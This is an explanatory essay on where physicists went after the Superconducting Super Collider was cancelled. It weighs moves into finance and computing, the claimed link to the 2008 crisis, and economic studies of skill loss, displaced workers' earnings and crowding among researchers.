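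The option example supports Mann. The mathematics and the simulation methods were the same, and a particle physicist would have had little trouble with either. This explains why physicists could move to finance, but it does not show that the cancellation was their reason for moving.

Blyth's label is also broader than it sounds, because it covers anyone with a scientific PhD who went into finance in the early 1990s. It would include a chemist who joined a bank in 1991. Neither Blyth nor his roommates had worked on the SSC. The label describes when these people entered finance, but it is easy to misread as the reason they did.

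### Physicists had been leaving for years

Physicists began moving to Wall Street in the late 1970s, after the post-Sputnik boom in physics had ended, according to CorpWatch. When Derman finished his PhD in 1973, there was already "a severe shortage of academic jobs", he told TradingMarkets' *Quants on Wall Street*. He and his wife, also an academic, kept moving and often could not find work in the same city. In 1980 he left particle physics for Bell Laboratories, and he was almost 40 when he joined Goldman Sachs in November 1985, according to Physics World's *The great escape to Wall Street*. The firm already had 10 or 20 quants.

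Others left for finance shortly before the SSC vote. In *Initial Employment of Physics Doctorate Recipients*, Ellis (1993) surveyed people who had earned their PhDs in 1992. A few theorists who had studied nonlinear dynamics, the mathematics of systems in which small changes can have large effects, had joined investment companies, hoping to apply it to economic forecasting. Four months after the vote, Hsu wrote that "many" recent PhDs had been forced to take jobs on Wall Street, but some of them must have gone before the vote.

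Britain is a useful comparison because its particle physicists mostly worked at CERN and had not lost a national project like the SSC. Of the seven students who started PhDs in high-energy physics at Imperial College London in 1992, three were working in finance in the City of London by 1998, Physics World reported. The group is tiny, and Physics World may have chosen it as a striking example for an article about physicists in finance. Still, it shows that a particle physics group could lose almost half of a year's students to finance without a cancelled collider at home.

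### How many physicists went into finance

Nobody kept a register of physicists in finance. In January 1997, Pimbley estimated from his own experience that between 100 and 1,000 physicists with PhDs worked in the field. An anonymous quant quoted by CorpWatch put the number on Wall Street at 1,000 in 2009. In 2011, Lubell's *Wall Street's Loss May Be the Nation's Gain* repeated an American Institute of Physics estimate of at least 1,000, but added that there were no hard figures.

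Better numbers exist for people starting their careers. The American Institute of Physics' *Employment Outlook for New PhDs Improves, as Other Fields Hire More Physicists* (1998) covers the class of 1996, surveyed the following winter. Of the new PhDs, 48% had potentially permanent jobs, and 57% of those jobs were outside physics. Of the people working outside physics, 45% were in engineering, 33% in software and 11% in business and finance. Together, these figures imply that about 3% of the class, or around 40 of its roughly 1,400 members, went straight into business or finance. The yearly flow was larger, because others joined banks after a postdoc. Physics World reported that no more than about 100 PhDs from all subjects became quants in London each year.

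| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Physics PhDs in finance, 1997 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Physicists in American financial services, 2011 | At least 1,000 |
| New American physics PhDs going straight into business or finance, class of 1996 | About 40 |
| New quants in London with PhDs in any subject, per year | Up to 100 |
| Half of the SSC Laboratory's physicists | 95 |

If half of the laboratory's 190 physicists had left the field and all of them had joined banks, 95 people would have moved into finance. That is more than the number of new PhDs who went straight into finance in two years. It is also almost all of the physicists in finance on Pimbley's lowest estimate, but less than a tenth on his highest. Even this extreme assumption would not explain most of the 1,000 or so physicists who later worked in finance.

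The real number must have been much smaller, because the physicists who left the laboratory also went into computing, consulting and other work. If they had divided in the same way as the class of 1996, 11% of the 95, or about 10 people, would have gone into business or finance. Banks may have found particle physicists more attractive than other physicists, because so many of them could write simulations. At three times the usual rate, the number would be about 30. Adding an equal number of users would raise the range to 20 to 60 people.

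Pimbley also wrote that the typical physicist in finance had come straight from a PhD or a postdoc, and that fewer had left established physics jobs. Many of the laboratory's physicists were established. Cas Milner, who went to Wall Street after four years at the laboratory, was probably a less typical physicist in finance than Blyth's roommates.

These estimates leave out the laboratory's engineers, the people TIME mentioned. TIME did not say how many there were, and engineers had more options for other work than particle physicists did.

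### What finance paid

Physicists also had a financial reason to go to Wall Street. University postdocs from the class of 1997 earned about $33,500 a year, according to APS. Pimbley wrote that someone who started in finance at $60,000 would usually be earning more than $100,000 within two years.

| Career stage | Physics | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| New PhD, United States, 1997 | About $33,500 as a postdoc | $60,000, passing $100,000 within two years |
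| Experienced, United States, 1997 | Levels off at about $100,000 | Up to about $750,000 as a quant |
| New PhD, Britain, late 1990s | About £20,000 as a postdoc | £35,000 to £50,000, and as much again in bonuses and perks |

Much of the pay in finance came as a year-end bonus, which could double or halve from one year to the next. A ten-hour day was short, and twelve hours was more common. A recruitment consultant told Physics World that London quants typically made £150,000 after a year, but recruiters had an interest in quoting high figures.

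*Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compares pay, education and job complexity in American finance with the rest of the private sector from 1909 to 2006. All three were high in finance until the 1930s, fell after the government imposed tight regulations during the Depression, and rose again from 1980 as it removed them. By 1984, for example, it had lifted its limits on the interest that banks could pay. Philippon and Reshef think strict rules leave skilled people less room to invent things, so banks hire fewer of them. They found that computers played a smaller part, since finance had been much the same kind of industry in the 1920s, before computers.

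Finance had been hiring more educated people for thirteen years before the vote. It paid them about what similarly educated people earned elsewhere until 1990, and its pay was still competitive rather than exceptional until the mid-1990s. By 2006 finance workers earned 50% more on average, although about half of the increase compensated them for less predictable earnings. The large rewards therefore came after most of Blyth's "SSC generation" had moved. These averages cover everyone from bank tellers to chief executives, so they are weak evidence about quants in particular. A physicist choosing in 1994 would in any case have compared a bank's offer with a postdoc's pay, which was much lower than what other skilled workers earned.

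### Did the SSC's end help to cause the 2008 crisis?

A stronger version of the story blames the cancellation for the 2008 financial crisis. In *Why Did Defunding Physics Lead to the Global Financial Crisis?*, on a physics discussion forum, Jones quoted a tweet by the physicist Geoff Penington. Penington wrote that Congress saved $8 billion by cancelling the SSC, and that physicists went to Wall Street with "fancy maths and dubious risk management". The crisis fifteen years later cost about $20 trillion, he wrote, which was "why you don't defund physics". He was joking, and most people on the forum took it that way, though one doubted the $20 trillion figure and another pointed out that the SSC would have cost more than $8 billion.

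Blyth makes a more careful version of the argument. He writes that it is "hard to prove a direct causal link" between the cancellation, the growth of financial engineering and the crisis, but that some of the crisis's roots might go back to October 1993. He calls what went wrong the "quant delusion", meaning too much confidence in mathematical models. He notes that the $700 billion Congress authorised for buying distressed assets in 2008 would have paid for about 65 Super Colliders.

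The models did have a serious weakness, which the option example shows: they greatly underestimated the chance of a crash. With a volatility of 20% a year, a share's price typically moves by about 1.3% a day. On 19 October 1987 the American stock market fell by more than 20%, about sixteen times that typical movement. Under the Black-Scholes model, a fall that large should never happen in the lifetime of the universe. Derman told CorpWatch that real markets "drift upward or cascade down". A trader cannot keep adjusting a hedge while the price is collapsing, so the model is most likely to fail during a crash, when a bank most needs it to work.

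Quants also helped make their employers look more scientific than they were. Nigel Goldenfeld, a physicist who founded a company selling investment software, put scholarly articles on its website, including some that criticised financial models. The sales staff told him this made the company look bad, and he took them down.

Critics in the press went further, with Smith (2009) writing in *Wall Street rocket scientists crash to Earth* that "rocket scientists helped make it happen". But even if quants deserve some of the blame, that does not mean the SSC's cancellation was at fault.

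One problem is that the models, and evidence of their weakness, came before the cancellation. Black, Scholes and Merton published their method twenty years before it, and the 1987 crash exposed the method's weakness six years before it. In 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Scholes and Merton among its directors, collapsed, and a group of banks rescued it with $3.65 billion. Merrill Lynch warned afterwards that financial models "may provide a greater sense of security than warranted". By 2008 the banks had known about the danger for at least ten years.

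Banks could also have found other people to do the work. One of the replies on the forum argued that Wall Street could have wrecked the economy without ex-physicists. Physics World reported that banks in London received hundreds of applications for a single quant job, and that half or more of the people they hired did not stay. If the 20 to 60 people from the SSC had stayed in physics, others would have taken their places. The same reasoning applies less strongly to physicists in general, because banks preferred them.

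Quants also rarely ran the banks. Until shortly before the crisis, they seldom became partners at firms such as Goldman Sachs. Eric Weinstein, a mathematical physicist who ran a hedge fund, told CorpWatch that quants had tried to warn people and that the crisis was "caused by business decisions". Goldenfeld compared the crisis to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which he saw as a failure of management and communication. Both men had an interest in defending quants, and Goldenfeld's story about his website shows that the warnings did not always reach customers.

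The link from the SSC to the financial crisis is therefore weak. Few of the people the cancellation displaced went to banks, the banks could have hired others instead, and the models would have existed without them.

### Cancellation, shortage and demand

Physics jobs were scarce in the early 1970s, but hardly any new physics PhDs went to Wall Street because banks had not yet begun to look for physicists. Up to 20% of new PhDs had no job offer when they graduated, according to Ellis. Most found work within six months, and from the middle of the decade more of them went into engineering and systems analysis. Derman stayed in academic research until 1980.

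By the end of the 1990s, finance was attracting physicists who had other choices. The physics job market had improved and the LHC was under construction, yet Lubell estimated that well over 500 people, most of them very young, came to a session called "Bullish on Wall Street" at the American Physical Society's March 2000 meeting. They could not all have been there because of the SSC, since many had probably been undergraduates or still at school when Congress cancelled it.

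Both forces were at work in 1993 and 1994, and the cancellation worsened the shortage by removing about 50 openings a year from a market already short of at least 350. If all 50 people who missed out each year had left physics and 11% of them had gone into business or finance, that would have been five or six extra people a year. The effect was probably larger among particle theorists, whom banks particularly wanted and whose university job prospects depended on the health of the field. Blyth's roommates might have stayed in physics if the SSC had gone ahead, but Goldman Sachs would then probably have hired two other people with PhDs.

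## What took physicists into computing?

Probably about three times as many physicists went into computing as into finance, although the move to Wall Street is better known. Of the new physics PhDs of 1996 who found permanent jobs outside physics, 33% went into software and 11% into business and finance. If the 95 or so physicists who left the SSC Laboratory for other fields had split the same way, about 30 would have gone into software. That estimate may be too high, because software companies were probably hiring faster in 1996 than in 1994, or too low, because particle physicists had done more computing than most new PhDs.

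### What particle physicists did with computers

The SDC and GEM detectors would have cost about $500 million each, so physicists tested the designs on computers first. They simulated large numbers of collisions with the Monte Carlo method, worked out what signals the sensors would produce, then changed the design and ran the programs again.

The finished detectors would have produced far more data than anyone could keep. According to the Superconducting Super Collider Laboratory's *Superconducting Super Collider A Retrospective Summary* (1994), each detector was planned to record at least 100 events a second out of 60 million bunch crossings, or about one in 600,000. Electronics and computers would have had to pick out the interesting ones while the beam was running. At one megabyte per event, and with the 3,754 hours of steady beam that the project aimed for each year, a detector would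 have recorded about 1.35 million gigabytes a year, while the disks of the laboratory's main simulation cluster held 200 gigabytes.

Physicists would then have had to turn the raw signals back into particle tracks. The laboratory estimated that processing and analysing the data from both detectors would take as much computing power as a million VAX-11/780s, a common minicomputer of the late 1970s. At 200 events a second, each event would take one VAX about 83 minutes. But the events are independent, so many machines can each work on a different one, and a network of cheap computers could do the job of a much more expensive supercomputer.

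Many institutions also had to write and share the same code. The laboratory, SDC and GEM set up a joint committee to decide which programs to develop together, and the laboratory began work with IBM on a common framework for them.

All of this work had commercial equivalents.

| Work in particle physics | Similar commercial work in the 1990s |
|---|---|
| Simulating collisions and detectors | Scientific and engineering software, such as programs for testing a car's design |
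| Selecting and storing data | Databases for customers, orders and stock |
| Running networks of workstations | Client-server systems, which were replacing mainframes |
| Writing code with other institutions | Developing and maintaining large software products |

Few physicists did everything in the table. Specialists ran most of the SSC Laboratory's networks and databases, while physicists mainly wrote and ran simulations and analysed data.

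SSC staff probably had an advantage over staff at older laboratories, because the SSC had no old computers or programs to support. It bought standard workstations, which were powerful desktop machines running Unix, and database software from Oracle, Sybase and Informix. *A model for computing at the SSC (Superconducting Super Collider)* had proposed using technologies already common in private industry. Staff who learned these systems could use them in many other jobs.

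### What happened to the SSC's computers

The simulation cluster, the Physics Detector Simulation Facility (PDSF), opened in March 1991. It included 32 Sun workstations and 32 from Hewlett-Packard. According to the Superconducting Super Collider Laboratory, it was as powerful as about 100 mainframes at a small fraction of the cost. About 750 scientists around the world used it in 1993. The laboratory also wrote that IBM and other manufacturers had since developed similar systems, but other physics laboratories were linking workstations too, so it is hard to say how much the SSC influenced the industry.

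*Project Definition Study for Research Facility Access & Science Education* (Rosen and Teplitz, 1994) looked for new uses for the SSC's facilities by asking Texas physicists, technology firms and university deans which ones they would use. Of the 542 people who replied, 40% to 46% wanted the high-performance computers for research, while only 8% to 12% wanted the refrigeration equipment and 10% to 12.5% the magnet workshops. These numbers are probably too high, because only about one in five people replied and expressing interest didn't commit them to anything. But the large difference suggests that computers were useful to many more organisations than magnet equipment was, and that people who could run the computers were probably useful to more organisations too.

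The laboratory also had up to 2,925 personal computers and 906 workstations. Rosen and Teplitz wanted to lend almost all of them to science teachers, 89% of whom said their classrooms had no network connection. The Energy Department did not fund the plan. Physics Today reported that the schools programme that did receive SSC equipment in 1995 got only "noncomputer assets". It is unclear where the office computers went.

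In 1996 the SSC's simulation cluster moved to Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California and became the Parallel Distributed Systems Facility, which kept the initials PDSF. NERSC, the Energy Department's computing centre at Berkeley, confirms on its *About PDSF* page that the facility started with the SSC's hardware. NERSC's *1998 Annual Report* (1998) records that the centre had replaced 32 Hewlett-Packard and 24 Sun workstations with Pentium processors. Those models match the ones in Texas, so most of the SSC's machines probably lasted only about two years at Berkeley.

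Berkeley Lab (2019) reported that physicists kept upgrading and using the cluster until April 2019. It helped with early analysis of data from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, whose director, Art McDonald, shared the 2015 Nobel Prize for showing that neutrinos change type. The cluster's support staff often had physics backgrounds. Jan Balewski, a former experimental physicist, said this helped the staff see when users asked for something they did not need.

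### Which skills employers wanted

John McGill, the accelerator physicist who spent his last year at the SSC shutting down its computers, also maintained the machines that ran its business systems. In the summer of 1993, the laboratory was moving its accounts and purchasing to Oracle databases and writing software that let people look up records, such as telephone listings, from their own desks. Many companies were making the same change, which is why employers called McGill about client-server systems.

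George Yost's case shows that knowing how to program was not enough. He taught himself Visual BASIC, which was for Windows programs, whereas the SSC's detector groups had relied on Unix workstations. Jim Dunlea, the consultant at Fidelity, got into finance through computing.

The physicists were also competing with people who already had computing careers. Dave Lambert, the computer scientist who returned to Schlumberger before the first layoffs, went back to a different job. He had previously worked in Houston, and now joined a division in Virginia Beach that made systems for selling petrol. His wife told the Associated Press, in a story printed in The Battalion, that other people were still "stressed out looking for jobs". Candy Robinson, a software engineer, expected her skills to get her another job.

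### From the software boom to data science

Physicists were working in computing before the SSC closed. Kirby and Czujko counted 7,300 physics PhDs working outside physics in American industry in 1989, some of them in computing and networking, but did not say how many were in each field.

Many more jobs opened up in the late 1990s. The survey of the class of 1996 implies that about 9% of all its new PhDs, or roughly 130 people, went straight into software, while about 40 went into business or finance. Physics Today's *The road taken* describes a later survey of more than 1,800 people who earned physics PhDs in 1996, 1997, 2000 or 2001. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), about 45% of these classes took potentially permanent jobs straight away, mostly in industry, and about 40% took postdocs. In 1992, two-thirds of new PhDs looking for work in the country had taken postdocs.

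People with only a bachelor's degree in physics also moved into software. Physics Today's *Physics bachelors at work* reported on about 400 people who had graduated between 1991 and 1993, during a recession. By 1998–99, 24% of them worked in software, more than in any other field.

Engineering overtook software after the boom, at least among new PhDs. In 2007 APS reported that engineering was the largest field for those in potentially permanent jobs. But AIP has since found that software is the most common field outside physics, accounting for almost a quarter of new PhDs in potentially permanent jobs.

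These surveys cover all of physics. The best evidence about particle physicists comes from *Study on the career trajectories of people with a working experience at CERN* (Bianchin, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed current and former members of CERN experiments. Among the respondents, 757 had left high-energy physics, and 58% of those worked for private companies. Within the private sector, 36% were in information technology and 12% in finance, almost exactly the same three-to-one ratio as in the class of 1996. The most common job title was software engineer, and more people found programming important in their new work than any other skill from CERN.

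Only 20% to 30% of the people contacted replied, and most of those who had left did so in the previous six or seven years. The results therefore describe the careers of people who worked on the LHC much better than those of people who left the SSC. They show that particle physicists were still moving into computing when they had a working collider. In 43% of cases, one reason for leaving was that the route to a permanent post was too insecure. Symmetry's *From physics to data science* reports that a few hundred people earn PhDs in particle physics each year, but only about a dozen permanent research posts open.

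Data scientists use programming and statistics to find patterns in large datasets. The work resembles picking out rare collisions, but the data may be about customers or machines. Many physicists now build artificial intelligence systems for similar purposes. APS News (2025) quotes one respondent to a survey of recent graduates who was developing computer vision software, which interprets images, for the semiconductor industry.

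A few physicists have had a large influence on AI. John Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, was the lead author of a 2020 paper showing that language models' errors fall in a regular mathematical pattern as the models, their training data and the available computing power grow. The next year he co-founded Anthropic, an AI company. Kaplan earned his doctorate long after the SSC closed, so his move is not evidence about the effects of the cancellation, but it shows that theorists, who usually did less programming than detector physicists, could also move into computing.

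### Computing or finance?

Banks were more willing than software companies to train physicists. Pimbley estimated that a physicist could be useful to a bank within six months, but nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for computing. Physicists already knew how to program, so they had less to learn for a computing job, but software companies often wanted experience with a particular product. Yost had to learn Visual BASIC at his own expense before anyone would hire him, while a new quant could learn about options after a bank had hired him.

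Computing jobs were available in more places than quant jobs, which were mostly in a few financial centres such as New York, London and Chicago. Rosen and Teplitz sent their survey to 1,330 technology firms, which they described as half of those in Texas, so the state must have had more than 2,600. Cas Milner sold his house at a loss when he left Dallas, and a physicist who found work at one of these firms might have avoided that. Still, Lambert moved to Virginia even though his skills were in demand.

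Finance usually paid more, and the most successful quants earned far more than most programmers. The difference in starting pay is smaller now. Physics Today's *Business, STEM jobs offer strong starting salaries to new physics PhDs* (2025) reports a median of $132,000 for business jobs in the classes of 2018 to 2022. The medians for software, data science, engineering and physics were all at least $115,000, so the median for business was at most 15% higher.

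Returning to university research from either field was difficult. Physics Today reported that about three-quarters of the academic physicists in the survey of boom-era graduates had done a postdoc, compared with 40% of those in industry. A new PhD who went straight to a bank or a software company had skipped that step. Both kinds of work also left little time to publish physics papers.

Computing offered a way to stay close to research, because experiments needed people who understood both physics and computers. Jeff Porter began using the Berkeley cluster as a postdoc in the mid-1990s. NERSC later hired him to work on grid computing, which links machines in different places to share large tasks. He then returned to Berkeley's Nuclear Science Division to lead American computing for ALICE, one of the LHC experiments.

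## Which skills carried over, and what did leaving cost?

A physicist who left the SSC for a software company could still use programming and statistics there, but had no use for years of experience with muon detectors. In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker drew a similar distinction between general skills, which make people more productive in many jobs, and specific skills, which help them only with their present employer. Statistics is a general skill, while knowing whom to call at the SSC Laboratory when a magnet failed a test was a specific one that became worthless when the laboratory closed.

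When people lose their jobs, other employers will pay for their general skills but not their specific ones. Someone with many specific skills earns more than any other firm would offer, and loses the difference if the job disappears.

Few skills are specific in this strict sense, though. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, complained that economists illustrate the idea with clichés such as knowing how to find the restrooms. An economics professor knows some useful things about one university, but far more about economics. Yet in many studies of pay, an extra year with the same employer raised earnings almost as much as an extra year of work in general, which knowing one's way around the building can't explain.

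Lazear proposed that other employers can use nearly every skill, but that they want skills in different proportions. His example was a small Silicon Valley company he knew that sold software for reducing tax bills. Its managers needed some knowledge of tax law, economics and Java programming. Thousands of firms wanted each of these skills, but hardly any wanted all three, so a manager who left would probably find a job that used only one or two of them.

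### A worked example

Lazear's model has two skills, A and B. Each employer gives A a weight λ between 0 and 1, and B gets the rest:

pay = λA + (1 − λ)B

Suppose a physicist has 10 units of field know-how and 6 of programming, and employers set pay by multiplying each skill by a weight and adding the results. A laboratory with weights of 0.7 for know-how and 0.3 for programming pays 7 + 1.8 = 8.8. A software company with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 pays the same person 1 + 5.4 = 6.4, or 27% less. The pay falls because the employers weight the skills differently, even though both value both skills and the physicist has forgotten nothing.

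| Know-how | Programming | Pay at the laboratory | Pay at the software company | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | −27% |
| 10 | 3 | 7.9 | 3.7 | −53% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A worker who changes jobs loses the difference between the two jobs' weights multiplied by the difference between the worker's two skills. The first physicist loses 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the second loses 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. The third is equally good at both skills and loses nothing. The loss is therefore largest for a specialist with very unequal skills who moves to a job with very different weights.

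The loss also depends on how many suitable jobs are available. If the first physicist gets a second offer, from an employer with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, it pays 8 and the loss shrinks to 9%. Economists call a market with many suitable offers thick. Lazear's model implies smaller losses in thick markets and larger ones for people leaving employers with unusual needs. The published version, *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (2009), gives the extreme case, in which only one firm wants a particular combination of skills. Slow or difficult job searches make a market thinner. Jim Dunlea had trouble explaining to employers what a GEM research associate did, so he probably faced a thinner market than his skills alone would have given him.

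People also choose which skills to build, and someone who expects to leave will learn what the rest of the market wants rather than what their present employer wants. Lazear simulated workers who make this choice before they know whether they will keep their jobs. His results imply the following losses for those who have to move, compared with those who stay.

| Chance of keeping the job | Loss if employers' weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Loss if each employer uses only one of the two skills |
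|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 60% | 17% | 37% |
| 90% | 23% | 47% |

Confidence in keeping a job more than doubles the loss when it ends. Physicists who moved to Texas expected the SSC to run for decades, so they had good reason to specialise. Jeff Bowers, the MIT student, instead added a computer engineering degree as insurance. In Lazear's model, a person who has prepared mainly for other jobs may even gain from losing the current one.

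### When leaving pays more

Lazear's two weights always add up to one, so a person who is equally good at both skills earns the same everywhere. In reality, some industries pay much more than others for the same skill. If a new employer keeps the weights of 0.1 and 0.9 but pays twice as much for each unit of programming, the first physicist earns 1 + 10.8 = 11.8, which is 34% more than at the laboratory. That physicist would break even at about 1.44 times the old price. The physicist with only 3 units of programming would still lose 19% at twice the old price, and would need about 2.6 times the old price to break even.

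Physicists who moved into finance fit this pattern. A postdoc who went from $33,500 at a university to $60,000 at a bank got a 79% raise. The first physicist in the example would gain that much only if the bank paid about 2.7 times as much for the second skill, which in a bank would include mathematics and simulation as well as programming. The real difference in price was probably smaller, because postdocs are trainees and earned less than experienced physicists.

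A physicist could earn more after leaving and still lose something. Banks had no more use for knowledge of quarks than software companies did, and the physicist's pay rose only because their other skills had become so valuable. Some scientists also accept lower pay because they like research, so part of what they lose by leaving does not appear in tax records.

### What displaced workers lose

Nobody collected the salaries of the SSC's former staff, but economists have studied other displaced workers. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used records covering 5% of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers from 1974 to 1986. Among people who had been with one firm for at least six years, they compared 9,568 who left between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. The records did not show why people had left, so they concentrated on firms that had shrunk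 by more than 30% from their late-1970s peak, to exclude most resignations and dismissals for poor work.

Six years after leaving a shrinking firm, people still earned $1,500 a quarter less, or 25% less, than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Their pay had started to fall behind about three years before they left, and it hardly recovered after the third year in their new jobs. People who left firms that were not shrinking lost about half as much at first and caught up within three to five years. The journal version of the study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), reported the same 25% loss and added that age and sex made little difference. Economists have since found losses lasting as long as 20 years, according to *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (2016).

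The size of the loss depended on where people went next.

| Old job | New job in the same industry | Different industry, same sector | Different sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 20% | 18% | 38% |
| Other sectors | 18% | 22% | 34% |

The last column fits Lazear's model, because a steelworker who moves to a shop probably uses fewer of the old skills than one who moves to a car factory. But the model does not easily explain why people who stayed in the same industry still lost about a fifth of their pay. They may have lost something specific to their old firm, such as a job that suited them unusually well. Industry is also a crude guide to skills, since an accountant and a welder can both work in steel. Jacobson and his colleagues could not settle which explanation was right.

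Later evidence gives skills a larger role in displaced workers' lost earnings than the loss of an employer that pays everyone well. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2020), a study of people who lost their jobs in the Great Recession, attributes only 11% of the lost earnings to losing such an employer. Most of the loss came from lower hourly wages, not shorter hours, and the most likely causes were the loss of specific skills or of a good match between worker and job. Lazear also cites research in which experience in an occupation raised pay about four times as much as experience with one employer. By that estimate, a physicist would lose more pay by leaving particle physics than by leaving the SSC laboratory for another job in the field.

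The 25% figure does not apply directly to the SSC. The laboratory had recruited most of its staff since 1989, so hardly anyone could have worked there for six years, and staff had less to lose that was specific to the laboratory. Many had much longer experience in physics, but they lost that only if they left the field. Jacobson and his colleagues also excluded anyone who had no earnings in Pennsylvania for a whole calendar year, so they missed people who moved to another state, as many physicists did.

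Their comparison of two cities applies more easily to the SSC physicists. Workers who lost their jobs around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was high, lost about $700 a quarter more in the long run than those around Philadelphia. SSC physicists who insisted on staying in physics faced a weak job market like Pittsburgh's, while programmers had better prospects. Even in a market as strong as Philadelphia's, the average loss would have been only 30% smaller.

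### Changing subject within research

A physicist could stay in research by moving to another subject, but would then have to compete with people who had worked on it for years. Hill and colleagues estimated this disadvantage in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025. For about 26 million papers, they measured how much the mix of journals each paper cited differed from the mix its authors had cited before. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of the papers furthest from it.

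The penalty appeared in almost every field and at every career stage, and it had grown over five decades. It also affected researchers who changed subject because of outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. This makes the finding more relevant to the SSC, where people moved because Congress had ended their project.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised its data but thought it neglected the benefits of changing subject. The reviewer also suggested that part of the pattern might come from the timing of rewards or from changes in what journals want to publish. The low average also includes a few great successes. Barry Barish went from GEM to gravitational waves and won a Nobel Prize. The Berkeley group that took its silicon detectors from SDC to ATLAS hardly pivoted, because it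 worked on the same problems and presumably read the same journals.

### Crowding

Physicists who stayed in their own subject could also lose if the number of jobs fell or if many experienced people arrived at once, as had just happened in mathematics. More than 1,000 mathematicians left the former Soviet Union after it collapsed, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), an NBER summary of work by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran.

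Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in isolation for decades and specialised in different things. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. An American who worked on integral equations faced many new rivals, while a statistician faced very few. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used this difference to estimate the effect of the Soviet newcomers. They measured how closely the past work of 29,392 American mathematicians matched the Soviet pattern, then compared their output before and after 1992.

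American mathematicians whose work completely matched the Soviet pattern published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than those whose work was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average mathematician's output. They were also about 50% more likely to stop publishing in any given year. Almost all of the increase in stopping was among people in the first ten years of their careers, for whom a complete match roughly tripled the rate. The effect on more experienced mathematicians was small and may have been zero.

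The American mathematicians who suffered most from the competition also had the most to learn from Soviet mathematics. Borjas and Doran found that only those who wrote papers with an émigré escaped the decline in highly cited work, and even they did not produce more of it than before. These 666 coauthors were not a random group, so they may have been unusually able to begin with. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran report that Americans moved away from the fields where many émigrés had arrived. Those who moved would then have faced whatever penalty comes with changing subjects.

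The SSC's cancellation removed posts in particle physics while leaving the number of physicists unchanged, which had a similar effect to an influx of new physicists. By the end of 1994, about 75 of the laboratory's physicists had new jobs in high-energy physics, equal to 3% of the roughly 2,500 physicists in the field. Soviet émigrés made up about 1% of American mathematicians, but wrote around 12% of the papers in the subjects Soviet mathematicians had focused on most. If physics worked like mathematics, the SSC physicists who found new posts shifted much of the harm to people at the start of their careers.

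### Accelerator physicists, detector physicists and theorists

Accelerator physicists had the most to lose by leaving. Their most valuable knowledge was about beams and magnets, and only a few laboratories in the world needed it. Lazear expected losses to be largest in new and unusual industries, and building a 54-mile superconducting collider was new and unusual work. Those who got jobs at Fermilab or CERN could keep using almost all of their knowledge, but the others had to rely on different skills. Employers called John McGill about computing, which he had picked up while closing the laboratory, but he can't have learned as much in that year as he had in his career in accelerator physics.

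Detector physicists had a more balanced mix of skills. They knew particular instruments, but they also wrote programs, analysed data and built electronics, skills that thousands of firms wanted. They also had the best chance of staying in research, because the LHC detectors needed nearly the same mix of skills as SDC and GEM. Their risk was closer to the first physicist's 27% than to the second's 53%, and they could gain by moving to a bank or a growing software company.

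The most senior detector physicists may have been less well placed than their juniors. George Yost had led a detector collaboration, which takes a rare ability that very few employers need. He was only starting to build skills in wider demand when he taught himself Visual BASIC.

Theorists' outcomes varied most. Few employers outside universities wanted their knowledge of particle theory, but banks would pay well for the mathematics they had used to develop it. Theorists who could also program, such as Emanuel Derman, could do very well. Those who did not want to work in a bank, or did not know that banks were hiring, had far fewer options. Malcolm Duncan's scientific background probably still had some value to a law firm with technology clients, but leaving physics also meant spending years at law school.

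### The person's loss and the field's loss

The person who leaves and the field that loses them often bear quite different costs.

| Move | Cost to the person | Cost to high-energy physics |
|---|---|---|
| Detector physicist from SDC to ATLAS | Small, apart from a long wait for data | Small, because the know-how stays in use |
| Accelerator physicist into computing | Probably large | Large, because few others have the same know-how |
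| Theorist into a bank | None in pay, but the end of a research career | Small, if another theorist takes the post |
| Young researcher out of physics | Varies with the new job | Small at first, but the field loses decades of later work |

When a field has too many applicants, it can lose one trained person without much harm because somebody nearly as good is waiting. There is some evidence for this from mathematics. American mathematicians published less after 1992, but the émigrés' papers roughly made up the difference, so total output hardly changed even though many careers ended early. A university that lost a young particle theorist to Goldman Sachs in 1994 could probably have filled the post several times over.

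This argument is weaker for knowledge that only a few people have. Borjas and Doran distinguish codified knowledge, which people write down in papers and books, from tacit knowledge, which stays in people's heads. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Around 1990 he asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor whose colleagues had worked extensively on such problems, and Diaconis soon expected to solve it.

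Written knowledge can be almost as hard to use when nobody is there to explain it. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. But after the Soviet Union collapsed and the authors became easy to reach, Americans cited old Soviet papers about 40% more often than the earlier trend would predict. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and English translations of the results had appeared in 1960 and 1961.

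Even a well-indexed archive would therefore not have preserved everything the SSC Laboratory's staff knew. Less was lost where the same knowledge existed elsewhere. Fermilab had built superconducting magnets before the SSC, and CERN was designing its own. The complete losses were knowledge of the SSC's own equipment, which was useless once the project had ended, and the team's experience of working together.

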